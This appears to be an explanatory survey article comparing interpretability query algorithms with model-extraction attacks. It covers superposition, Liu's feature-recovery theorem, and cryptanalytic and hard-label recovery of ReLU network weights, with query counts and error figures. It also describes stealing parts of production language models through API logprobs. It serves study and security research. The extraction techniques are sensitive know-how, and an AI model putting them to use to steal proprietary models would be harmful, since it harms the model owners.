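# Interpretability algorithms and model parameter extraction: what they share, and what that means for tools, APIs and weight security

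## Learning what is inside a network by querying it

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Model extraction, a topic in computer security, is the study of what an outsider can learn about a private model by using it. Researchers developed the two separately and for different reasons, yet some of their algorithms have the same form. They send chosen inputs to a network, record the outputs, and calculate what must be inside the network to produce them. How far algorithms from one field can serve the purposes of the other has become a practical question, because AI companies sell access to models whose internals they keep secret, and outside auditors want to see more of those internals.

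### Weights, hidden states and the API

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix A, adds a second list b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function g to each result, computing g(Ax + b). A common choice of g is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The designer chooses g and the architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the layers. Training sets the numbers in A and b, which are called the weights, or parameters. Together with the designer's choices, they determine everything the network computes. Each row of A, with its entry in b, makes up a hidden unit, or neuron.

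A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each layer produces a vector called the hidden state, and the number of entries in that vector is the hidden dimension. The output layer, a matrix W, turns the final hidden state h into a vector z of scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary: z = Wh. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs.

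If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their logprobs are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The logprobs preserve the gaps between the logits but not their overall level, since logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

In real language models, the vocabulary is far larger than the hidden dimension. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give the example of the LLaMA models, which have hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used this difference in size to recover the output layer of two commercial OpenAI models.

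Most users can reach such a model only through an application programming interface (API), a program on the provider's servers that takes their text, runs the model and returns whichever outputs the provider has chosen to share. This is called query access, and it lets users choose inputs and see outputs but not weights or internal values.

### Feature directions and superposition

Early interpretability researchers inspected individual neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). But many neurons respond to several unrelated things at once, and this seems to be normal in large language models.

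So most researchers now look for feature directions instead. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Its feature direction is the direction in the space of hidden states along which the network is thought to encode it. If this is right, a hidden state is a sum, x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, where each v is a feature direction and x is the strength of that feature in the current text. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tentatively favoured defining it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

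A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many *nearly* perpendicular ones. Networks can use these to represent more than d features, which is called superposition. In their best-known demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

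Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature present, which is tolerable only if few are present at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition as requiring both that the directions overlap and that a single decoding rule can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. How often large trained networks meet that standard is much less certain than the toy result, and Elhage and colleagues found it very unclear what carries over from their toy models.

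### Copying a model and recovering its weights

An extraction attacker has different concerns, which depend on the motive. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service and needs a model that performs the same task. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants to learn how this particular model behaves, including its errors, to compromise it later, for instance by finding inputs that fool it.

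Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is usually enough for theft. It copies the model's behaviour but not its weights. *SoK* (2025), a review of watermarking, describes the standard version for language models, in which the attacker collects a hosted model's answers to a set of prompts and fine-tunes a local model on the pairs. The security literature often calls this model extraction too. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack as an attempt to replicate a target's functionality. Parameter extraction is narrower and means recovering some or all of a model's weights from its responses to queries. Policy discussions can easily confuse the two, because "stealing a model" can mean either.

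Distillation can work with few queries. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tried it in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* on a network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers. Their simulated attacker had the original training pictures but not the labels. With 250 queries, it trained a copy that got 95.8% of the test digits right, compared with 97.4% for the original.

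That figure measures accuracy, which is how often the copy is correct. Fidelity is how often the copy agrees with the original, whether or not the original is correct. Jagielski and Papernot illustrate the difference with a model that separates dots from crosses with a straight line and misclassifies four points. A copy that classifies every point correctly is more accurate than the original but disagrees with it on those four, while a copy that repeats the four mistakes has perfect fidelity on those points. At the extreme, a functionally equivalent copy agrees with the original on every possible input.

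Training alone did not achieve functional equivalence when Jagielski and colleagues tried to copy a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, even though they gave the attacker advantages including the original's training data and random starting values. Fidelity on ordinary test pictures peaked at 93.7%, compared with 93.4% without the shared randomness. On random noise, the two figures fell to 65.7% and 60.2%. Tiny differences in the order in which graphics chips do arithmetic were enough to make training produce a different network.

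The 93% figure comes from one small network on one dataset and may not hold elsewhere, but the direction of the result is convincing. Training pushes a copy to agree with the original where the attacker has data, and leaves it free to differ elsewhere. Recovering the weights removes that freedom, but it is limited to much simpler networks. The largest model that Jagielski and colleagues targeted by distillation was an image classifier with 193 million weights, whereas their direct recovery of weights worked only on networks with a single hidden layer.

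### The scale of access

Which of these things is possible depends on what the outsider can see and control. Auditors usually distinguish three levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access as having limited information about the system's inner workings, and white-box access as having unrestricted access to the system, including its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts current practice in the same way.

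The grey-box category is too broad for comparing interpretability with extraction. Charnock and colleagues use it for access to logprobs, logits and the activations of inner neurons. The difference between seeing logprobs and seeing inner activations is most of what matters for the comparison, so a finer scale helps.

| Access | What the outsider gets | Methods for studying the model |
|---|---|---|
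| Text only | Generated text | Behavioural tests |
| Top few logprobs | Scores for the likeliest next tokens | Some comparisons between model versions |
| All logits | A raw score for every token in the vocabulary | The same comparisons without gaps; analysis of the space the outputs occupy |
| Representation-space access | Responses to chosen vectors fed into an internal part | Query algorithms for feature directions and for attention weights |
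| Activations and gradients | Internal values, and how the output shifts when they change | Probes, sparse autoencoders, much circuit tracing |
| Full weights | Everything, including the ability to copy the model | All of the above, and decomposition of the weights themselves |

Most outside evaluators still have text-only access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of current third-party evaluations. Access to a few logprobs is enough for some useful auditing. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's top-ranked next tokens before and after fine-tuning to infer what the fine-tuning was for. The method needs only the ranking, so logprobs work as well as logits, but it struggles when an API returns perhaps five tokens and the two lists barely overlap. Access to the complete set of logits is mostly theoretical. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production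 model whose API returned it. Returning more scores does expose more about the model, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a model's top logits retain much of the information in its hidden states.

Representation-space access, the least familiar entry, is the ability to feed chosen vectors, rather than text, directly into an internal part of a model. Tokens are discrete, so there is no word a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog", but with vectors an experimenter can move an input by any amount in any direction and measure the response. Much of the theory assumes this ability. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner submit any sequence of vectors, and *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) assumes that the learner knows the representation space and can query points in it.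 A customer typing prompts into a chatbot can't query the model in either way. The place of this access in the ranking is somewhat arbitrary, since someone who has it might see only a single output number and no logits.

Nearly all the familiar interpretability methods are in the bottom two rows of the table. Shi and colleagues sort the methods for recovering features into four families. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on hidden states to test for a property they have named in advance. Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled hidden states, so that each state is a sum of a few entries. Transcoders apply the same idea to the computation a layer performs on hidden states, which makes them useful for circuit tracing, which tries to follow how features in one layer produce features in the next. Methods in the fourth family split the trained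 weights into components. All four families start from activations or weights, and someone who has a model's activations is usually running the model from its weights.

Most interpretability tools therefore require the weights that a thief is trying to steal, so they do not help someone who has only API access. Query algorithms such as Liu's are the exception, and they are the only reason the overlap between interpretability and parameter extraction deserves attention.

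Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on a model indirectly, without being able to copy its weights. They classify this as enough for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. But even full access does not guarantee the right answer. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

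### What no query can reveal

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(x + 2)

At x = 3 the first unit contributes 4, the second contributes 15, and the output is 19. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes the stored list of weights but leaves the output the same at every x, because the order of a sum makes no difference. Doubling the first unit's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight replaces 2·ReLU(x − 1) with 1·ReLU(2x − 2), which still contributes 4 at x = 3.

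A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves every output the same, so querying the network cannot detect it. The units in a layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the outputs, and there are also infinitely many possible rescalings. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many more symmetries. For example, in attention, which a language model uses to relate tokens to one another, the query and key weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so any invertible transformation of one can be cancelled by a matching change to the other.

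This is why Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction, with every weight identical to the original's, a strawman. Outputs alone can at best be used to find a network that behaves identically to the original. That is enough for a thief, but it may not be enough for an interpretability researcher. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible transformation to a model's word vectors, undo it in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically but whose axes all mean something different. A feature direction in such a space is therefore defined only relative to one choice of coordinates.

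An internal quantity is identifiable if the model's input-output behaviour determines it. This can depend on small details. If a network's output is a sum of responses to features and each response is linear, the sum is also linear, and countless different sets of features would produce it. Liu proves that if the responses are nonlinear, the individual feature directions are identifiable up to sign, even in superposition, provided no two of them nearly coincide. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that queries determine the merged weights of a single attention head (one copy of the attention mechanism) unless its output is always zero. With several heads in parallel, as in real language models, different weights can give exactly the same function even when they are not just a reordering of the same heads.

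Identifiability also does not guarantee that extraction is feasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. Finding that fraction can take a number of queries exponential in the network's width, so any efficient method must assume that its target is not such a network.

The mathematics is the same for an auditor and a thief, who differ in whether they have permission and in what they do with the result. Liu presents the same query model as the natural setting for interpretability and as a description of model stealing, and Bhattamishra and colleagues treat parameter recovery both as an attack and as a way of learning what a model's behaviour reveals. Even a single measurement can serve both purposes. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the geometry of a model's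 outputs to estimate a hidden dimension that OpenAI had not published, and showed that customers can use the same geometry to detect an unannounced change of model. They preferred to think of this as a feature of the API rather than a bug. The overlap also affects the recommendation by Charnock and colleagues to give evaluators wider access, because the logprobs that make an estimate of a model's dangerous capabilities more precise also let an outsider work out its hidden dimension.

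## Recovering feature directions in superposition from queries

Liu's algorithm, from December 2025, is the clearest case of an interpretability method that needs only queries. Liu proves when it succeeds, but the paper reports no experiments, even on toy networks.

### The model and the oracle

Liu assumes that the network, or the part of it under study, computes a sum:

f(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + σ₂(v₂·x) + … + σₙ(vₙ·x)

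Here x is a point in a representation space with d dimensions, and each v is a feature direction of length 1. The projection v·x measures how far x extends along v, and the response function σ converts it into the feature's contribution to the output. Each feature can have its own response function, and the learner knows none of them in advance. The features are in superposition because there can be more of them than dimensions.

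The learner can submit any input x to an oracle, which returns a single number within ε of f(x). An adversary could choose the error to mislead the learner, as long as it never exceeds ε.

Liu's feature directions are the ones along which a later computation reads the network's hidden state. They differ slightly from those in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where a feature direction is what the network adds to its hidden state when the feature is present. The two are the same in the simplest toy models but can differ in other networks.

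A ReLU network with one hidden layer fits Liu's model exactly, because each unit projects the input onto a direction, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Finding the feature directions of such a network means finding each unit's incoming weights up to scale, so interpretability and parameter extraction are nearly the same task here.

### Which directions the outputs determine

If three feature directions lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120° to the horizontal axis, the projections of a point (x, y) onto them are x, 0.5x + 0.87y and −0.5x + 0.87y.

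Suppose first that every response is linear and returns the projection itself. The output is then x + 1.73y, which is twice the second projection. A network with a single feature at 60° and a response twice as strong would give the same output for every input, so no number of queries can separate the three features.

If every response is instead the absolute value and y is held at 1, then as x increases, the output's slope starts at −2 and changes to −1 at x = −1.73, to 1 at x = 0 and to 2 at x = 1.73. Each change is a crease, where one of the projections passes through zero. With y held at 2, the outer creases move to −3.46 and 3.46. The creases therefore lie on three straight lines through the origin, each perpendicular to one of the feature directions, and a plot of the outputs would show all three lines.

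The outputs settle the directions in this example but not quite the responses. The first projection plus the third equals the second, so adding the first and third to the output and subtracting the second changes nothing. Doing so turns the three absolute values into three ReLUs:

2·ReLU(v₁·x) + 2·ReLU(−v₂·x) + 2·ReLU(v₃·x)

The two formulas agree everywhere. At the point (−1, 0), for example, both give 2. An interpretability researcher would still describe the two networks differently, because the output responds to a feature on both sides of zero in one network and on only one side in the other. The outputs give no reason to prefer either description. In the general case, Liu therefore promises recovery of the nonlinear features' directions and the function as a whole, but not of each response separately.

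Even nonlinear responses do not always determine the directions. The function x² + y² has two features, one along each axis, and each feature's response is the square of its input. Rotating the axes by 45° gives ((x + y)/√2)² + ((x − y)/√2)², which is the same function. At the point (3, 4), the original features contribute 9 and 16 and the rotated ones contribute 24.5 and 0.5, but both pairs add up to 25. Any other pair of perpendicular axes also gives the same function.

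*Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) gives a uniqueness result that limits how much two such explanations can differ. A ridge function varies in only one direction, like each term in Liu's sum. Under mild conditions, once k directions are fixed, no two of them parallel, the functions in a sum of ridge functions are unique up to polynomials of degree at most k − 2. To compare two explanations, one can pool their directions and set an explanation's function to zero for any direction it does not use. The two explanations of x² + y² use four directions in total, so the result allows the degree-2 polynomials by which their functions differ.

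Liu rules out such cases by requiring each response to be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds a fixed limit L. This excludes x², whose slope, 2x, grows without limit. The only polynomials that meet the condition on the whole line are constants and linear functions, so linear responses are the only remaining obstruction.

Liu's condition limits the slope on the whole line, but it still allows a response that is quadratic between −1 and 1, where the slope of x² never exceeds 2, and levels off further out. Two such features would look like x² + y² to anyone who queried only near the origin, so the learner has to query far enough out to see the responses stop being quadratic.

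### From lines to tubes to a search

The Fourier transform rewrites a function as a combination of waves. Each wave corresponds to a point in frequency space. The point's direction from the origin is the wave's direction, and its distance from the origin is the wave's frequency. A single feature's contribution, σ(v·x), changes only along v, so it contains only waves that run along v. Its Fourier transform is therefore nonzero only on the line through the origin in the direction v.

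Adding n features gives n lines in frequency space. These lines meet only at the origin, even if there are far more lines than dimensions, so the features are separate everywhere else. Superposition therefore does little harm here, even though the features interfere with one another at practically every input x.

A technical problem is that σ(v·x) never fades in the directions perpendicular to v, so its transform is infinitely concentrated on the line and is not an ordinary function. Liu deals with this by multiplying f by a bell-shaped Gaussian weight, e^(−|x|²/2ℓ²), which fades at distances beyond ℓ. The transform of one feature at the frequency point y is then the product of three factors:

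- the one-dimensional transform of the reweighted response, evaluated at v·y
- the constant ℓ^(d−1)
- e^(−ℓ²r²/2), where r is the distance from y to the line

The last factor is negligible when r is much larger than 1/ℓ, so the line becomes a thin tube that narrows as ℓ increases.

The remaining step is to find the tubes. Checking every point is infeasible, since a grid with ten values per coordinate has 10¹⁰⁰ points in 100 dimensions. Liu adapts a search that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin devised for cryptography in 1989 and that Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour turned into a learning algorithm. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the original version, in which the inputs are strings of bits. In that version the waves are parity functions, each of which indicates whether some subset of the bits contains an odd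 number of ones. The search builds up the important subsets one bit at a time. For each partial subset, it estimates the total squared weight of all the parity functions that match it so far, and drops the partial subset if the total is too small.

With 20 bits there are about a million subsets. The squared weights add up to 1, so at each stage at most ten partial subsets can hold a tenth or more of the total. If the search keeps only those, it makes at most 20 estimates at each of 20 stages, or 400 in all.

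Liu's version does the same with the coordinates of frequency space, measured along randomly chosen perpendicular axes. At each stage it considers a slice, the set of frequency points whose first k coordinates are close to given values. The algorithm discards the slice if it holds little weight, and otherwise goes on to the next coordinate.

The learner can't observe Fourier weight directly, but an identity turns the weight near a slice into an average of terms of the form

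f(x − s/2) · f(x + s/2) · (a wave factor that depends on s)

over random points x and random shifts s. The shift involves only the k coordinates that the search has reached, so the two points agree in all the others. Since the expression contains only values of f, queries are enough to estimate it.

Liu must also keep the surviving slices from multiplying. The algorithm tries every value on a grid for the first two coordinates, leaving out a neighbourhood of the origin. Because the axes are random, the lines' projections onto this plane are very likely to stay apart. When they do, each grid point is close to at most one projection, so the search follows at most one candidate per grid point from the third coordinate on.

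Leaving out the origin is necessary because all the tubes meet there, and the linear and quadratic cases also fail there. After reweighting, the transform of a polynomial response stays within roughly 1/ℓ of the origin, too close to tell which line it belongs to. Liu proves that if a Lipschitz response is not too close to linear, its transform must have appreciable weight at distances of about 1/√ℓ or more. With ℓ = 10,000, these distances are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants, which is far enough apart to distinguish such a feature from whatever lies near the origin.

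For each direction it finds, the algorithm estimates the transform at points along that direction and inverts it to reconstruct the response. It then sums these reconstructions to estimate f.

### The theorem and its cost

The theorem has three main conditions. The sine of the angle between any two feature directions must be at least some γ, so that no two nearly coincide (opposite directions count as the same). Every response must have slope at most L. The oracle's error ε must be smaller than a certain inverse polynomial in the other quantities. The algorithm then returns, with probability as close to 1 as desired, a function within ε′ of f at every point up to distance R from the origin. Its query count and running time are polynomial in d, n, L, R, 1/γ and 1/ε′. A companion result is that the algorithm finds the direction, up to sign, of every feature whose response is far enough from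 linear.

Liu first proves this for responses between −1 and 1, which can be linear only if they are constant, and then extends the result by applying the same algorithm to the slopes of f. The slopes are bounded because the responses are Lipschitz. A linear response has a constant slope, so it gives the algorithm no direction to recover.

These conditions are milder than those of most methods for recovering features. They do not require features to be sparse, the responses to share a known shape, or n to be smaller than d.

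The polynomial guarantee is weak in practice, though. Liu does not give the degree of the polynomial, but one step of the proof needs the noise to be below about Δ²/(10⁶ℓ¹⁰), where Δ is the desired accuracy of the directions and ℓ is at least 20(R + L)/Δ. With R = L = 1 and Δ = 0.1, ℓ is at least 400, and the noise can be no larger than about 10⁻³⁴. Double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. Liu does not try to keep these powers small, so the limit may reflect the proof more than the problem. The theorem shows that the task is not exponentially hard, but not that anyone could carry it out on a real model.

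### Random samples and chosen queries

In most machine learning, the learner receives randomly drawn inputs and their outputs. Theorists believe that Liu's problem is intractable in that setting, and the reason is visible in the search, which compares outputs at pairs of points that agree in every coordinate it has not yet reached. A learner who chooses the inputs can construct such pairs, but two random bit strings agree on 80 given positions only about once in 10²⁴ attempts, and two random points in a continuous space essentially never agree exactly.

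The standard example is a parity function with noise. The learner sees random strings, each labelled by whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. Servedio reports that the fastest known algorithm takes time 2^(O(n/log n)) for strings of n bits, and that researchers commonly believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The problem is easy if the learner can choose the inputs. Galbraith, Laity and Shani (2016), in *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients*, point out that a noisy parity function still has one large Fourier coefficient, which is what the search is designed to find. They also report the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find such coefficients in general when it cannot choose the inputs.

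An even closer comparison comes from Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, because their target is Liu's model with a single feature:

f(x) = cos(2πγ w·x)

Here γ is a frequency of at least 2√d, not Liu's separation, and w is the hidden direction. The learner receives Gaussian random points and their outputs, with a small error. Song and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm could do even slightly better than a trivial guess, there would be an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems on which some modern cryptography relies. An exponential-time algorithm needs only a number of samples roughly proportional to d, so the samples contain enough information, but no efficient way to use them is known. In 100 dimensions the frequency is at least 20, and two random points typically lie about 28 full cycles apart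 along w, so without knowing w, the learner can't infer anything useful about the output at one point from the output at the other.

The same cosine satisfies Liu's conditions. Its slope is at most 2πγ, which is polynomial in d if γ is, and the hardness result holds at every inverse-polynomial noise level, including levels low enough for Liu's algorithm. So a learner that chooses its inputs can efficiently recover some functions that, if the cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient learner can learn even weakly from random inputs.

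This contrast depends on the noise. Song and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that learns the cosine from only d + 1 random samples if the errors are exponentially small.

Liu also cites *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) for the hardness of learning from samples, but this is weaker support because the paper covers a harder task than Liu's and a narrower class of algorithms. A statistical query asks for an average over random examples, accurate to a stated tolerance, and does not let the algorithm choose an input. The paper shows that algorithms restricted to such queries need exponentially many of them to fit a ReLU as well as possible when the labels may be arbitrarily wrong.

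These are all worst-case results, so they don't show that the features of a trained network are hard to learn from samples. Trained networks may well respond more smoothly than a cosine that oscillates 20 times per unit of distance.

Some networks are hard to learn even with chosen queries. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) uses pseudorandom functions. These functions have a secret key, and no efficient observer can tell their outputs from random ones, even by choosing the inputs. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a ReLU network of depth 6 can compute such a function, and a learner that could predict the network from queries would break the cryptography. These networks are built to be hard to learn, and training might never produce one. But they show that Liu's theorem depends on the simple additive form of f as well as on the freedom to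 choose x, and that no similar theorem can cover all deep networks unless the assumption is false.

### Sparse autoencoders and Liu's algorithm

A sparse autoencoder learns from whatever hidden states it is given and relies on sparsity to separate the features. Liu's algorithm needs neither activations nor sparsity, but it has to put specifically chosen vectors into the representation space.

The guarantees also differ. Shi and colleagues describe a variant of the sparse autoencoder that provably recovers features if the activations arise in the way its designers assume. They also cite an analysis showing that, in particular settings, the best possible sparse autoencoder finds the true features only when these are extremely sparse. Another analysis they cite shows that very different dictionaries can satisfy the training objective. The sparse autoencoders researchers usually train on language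 models are therefore not guaranteed to find the network's own directions. Liu's guarantee is also conditional, and nobody has shown that any part of a real language model meets its conditions.

Even if sparse autoencoders and Liu's algorithm both worked perfectly, they would not return the same list of directions. Shi and colleagues note that a feature can be readable from a hidden state even though the model never uses it afterwards. A sparse autoencoder can pick up such a feature, but Liu's algorithm finds only directions that affect the output. Liu's algorithm may, however, find a direction that matters only for hidden states the model never reaches in normal use.

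### Distance from real models, and what Liu says about stealing them

The theorem assumes a known representation space and continuous inputs, so it does not cover ordinary API customers, who can send only text. The algorithm also spreads its queries over distances of about ℓ, much larger than the radius R within which it reconstructs the function, so the additive model has to hold at those distances too. Interpretability researchers mostly want to explain how a network processes the hidden states that real text produces, which may have little to do with how it processes vectors hundreds of times longer.

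The additive form is the most serious restriction. Suppose a network detects text that is both in French and about a dog by computing ReLU(v₁·x + v₂·x − 1), where v₁ and v₂ are the directions for "French" and "dog". This function depends on x only through its dot product with v₁ + v₂, so it counts as one feature with one direction in Liu's model. The algorithm would return that direction instead of the two a researcher was hoping for, although its answer would be mathematically correct and unique. If the part of the network under study is far from any sum of this form, the theorem gives no guarantee.

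Liu acknowledges the connection with model stealing and cites the two 2024 studies that measured OpenAI's models through their API. Liu had already written on the subject with Ankur Moitra in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2025). The theorem is useful for both interpretability and model stealing because the algorithm returns the feature directions together with a working copy of f. The copy is accurate to within ε′ at every point within the radius R, which is a much stronger guarantee than agreement on a set of test inputs. But Liu proves this for an idealised function and does not attempt it on a deployed model.

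## Recovering the weights of hidden layers from queries

Liu's theorem comes without experiments, but cryptographers have experimented with a closely related task. Since 2020 they have queried small trained networks and recovered their hidden-layer weights, in some cases to ten decimal places. Nearly all of this work depends on the sharp corner in the ReLU.

### Creases in a ReLU network

Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden unit:

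f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(3x + 4y − 5)

Where 3x + 4y is less than 5, the unit is off and the output is zero. Where it is more than 5, the unit is on and the output is 6x + 8y − 10. The graph looks like a sheet of paper folded along the line 3x + 4y = 5. Across this crease, the slope in the x direction changes from 0 to 6 and the slope in the y direction from 0 to 8. These changes are in the ratio 3:4, the same as the unit's incoming weights, so measuring them at a single point on the crease gives the direction of the unit's weight vector.

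The crease doesn't determine the scale of the weights, since 1·ReLU(6x + 8y − 10) is the same function as 2·ReLU(3x + 4y − 5). This is the rescaling symmetry described earlier, and it doesn't hinder an attacker. The crease doesn't determine the sign either, which is more of a problem. The function 2·ReLU(−3x − 4y + 5) has its crease in the same place, and its slopes also rise by 6 and 8 across it, from −6 and −8 to zero. With one unit, an attacker can easily tell the two functions apart by checking which side is flat. In a larger network, the other units add their own slopes, so neither side is flat and the attacker needs another way to find the sign.

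As long as no unit switches on or off, every layer of a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant, and so does the whole network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) describes how the input space divides into regions, with the network linear within each region and a crease between neighbouring regions wherever a unit switches. First-layer creases are straight, but a second-layer crease bends where it crosses a first-layer one, because second-layer units take the first layer's outputs as input.

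The slopes on the two sides of a crease made by a deeper unit differ by a multiple of Fᵀw, where w holds the unit's incoming weights and F is the combined matrix of the earlier layers in that region. An attacker who has recovered the earlier layers knows F and can solve for w, usually from several points. Extraction therefore runs from the first layer to the last, and an error in one layer affects all the later ones.

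### From logistic regression to eight hidden layers

Theorists have studied how to reconstruct a network from queries since the early 1990s. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that prediction APIs expose enough information to copy several simple kinds of model. Logistic regression is the easiest to copy. It outputs a probability p, and ln(p/(1 − p)) is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, and 101 suitable answers determine them.

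In 2019 Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that a learner can use queries to efficiently recover a ReLU network with one hidden layer if the units' directions are linearly independent. That condition excludes superposition because it allows no more units than dimensions. Jagielski and colleagues also recovered networks with one hidden layer. In 2020 David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed that a learner can work out a deeper network's architecture and weights from how the creases, where ReLU units switch on or off, bend and meet.

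In the same year, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov argued at the CRYPTO conference that model extraction is a code-breaking problem. Like many ciphers, a neural network alternates linear and nonlinear steps, and its weights correspond to the secret key. Their attack applied to networks with any number of hidden layers and needed only a polynomial number of queries. However, it had to find the signs by trying combinations, and a layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations.

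Isaac Canales-Martínez, Adi Shamir and colleagues removed this obstacle in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) by finding the signs in polynomial time. They tested the method on a network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights. It works on probabilities as well as logits, because the softmax function is smooth and so doesn't hide the creases. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), later teams combined the 2020 and 2023 methods into a complete attack in 2024 and extended it to deeper layers in 2026.

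These attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as inputs, and receives outputs computed to high precision. An image service that accepts only whole-number pixel values does not meet the assumption about inputs, and a language model that accepts only tokens is even further from meeting it.

### When only the predicted class is visible

Many classifiers return a label such as "cat" but no scores. Cryptographers call this the hard-label setting. Each answer from a ten-class classifier carries at most 3.3 bits, and a small change to almost any input leaves the label unchanged. The attacker can observe only the decision boundary, where the label changes.

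The decision boundary still bends where it crosses a crease. Suppose a classifier with two inputs outputs "cat" when y + ReLU(x) is greater than 1. Its decision boundary is the horizontal line y = 1 for negative x and the falling line y = 1 − x for positive x. The boundary bends at (0, 1), on the unit's crease, x = 0.

A bend in the decision boundary is less informative than a change of slope in the raw output, because labels give the boundary's orientation on each side of the bend but not how steeply the logits change there. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) shows that one bend confines the unit's direction to a plane, which is no help with only two inputs. It also shows that with three or more inputs, two bends on the same first-layer crease generally determine the direction, provided the attacker can tell that both belong to the same unit.

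Matching bends to units takes a large part of the computation. Yi Chen and colleagues published the first hard-label attack in 2024, and it took exponential time. In 2025 Carlini and new co-authors published one that they argued runs in polynomial time, but their demonstration left out the matching step. They estimated that a straightforward version of that step, comparing a million bends in pairs, would take weeks. In the demonstration, they also read some quantities from inside the network that an outsider could not see.

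Chen, Tang and colleagues sped up the matching and ran the recovery of unit directions using only labels. Their first target had 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units each, and was trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The second was LeNet-5, a small image classifier whose convolutional layers apply the same few weights to every patch of an image.

| Target of Chen and colleagues | Queries | Largest error in a weight |
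|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 21 million | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Second hidden layer | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Third hidden layer (26 of 64 units) | 4.9 billion | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

For the fully connected network, the figures cover the units' directions without their signs. The attack is very precise but needs many queries. The two convolutional layers of LeNet-5 have 2,550 weights, excluding biases, so the attack used about 800,000 queries per weight. At a thousand queries a second, the attack would take 24 days. An earlier attack on LeNet-5 that saw the raw outputs needed about 164 million queries in total, a thirteenth as many, but recovered the weights less accurately.

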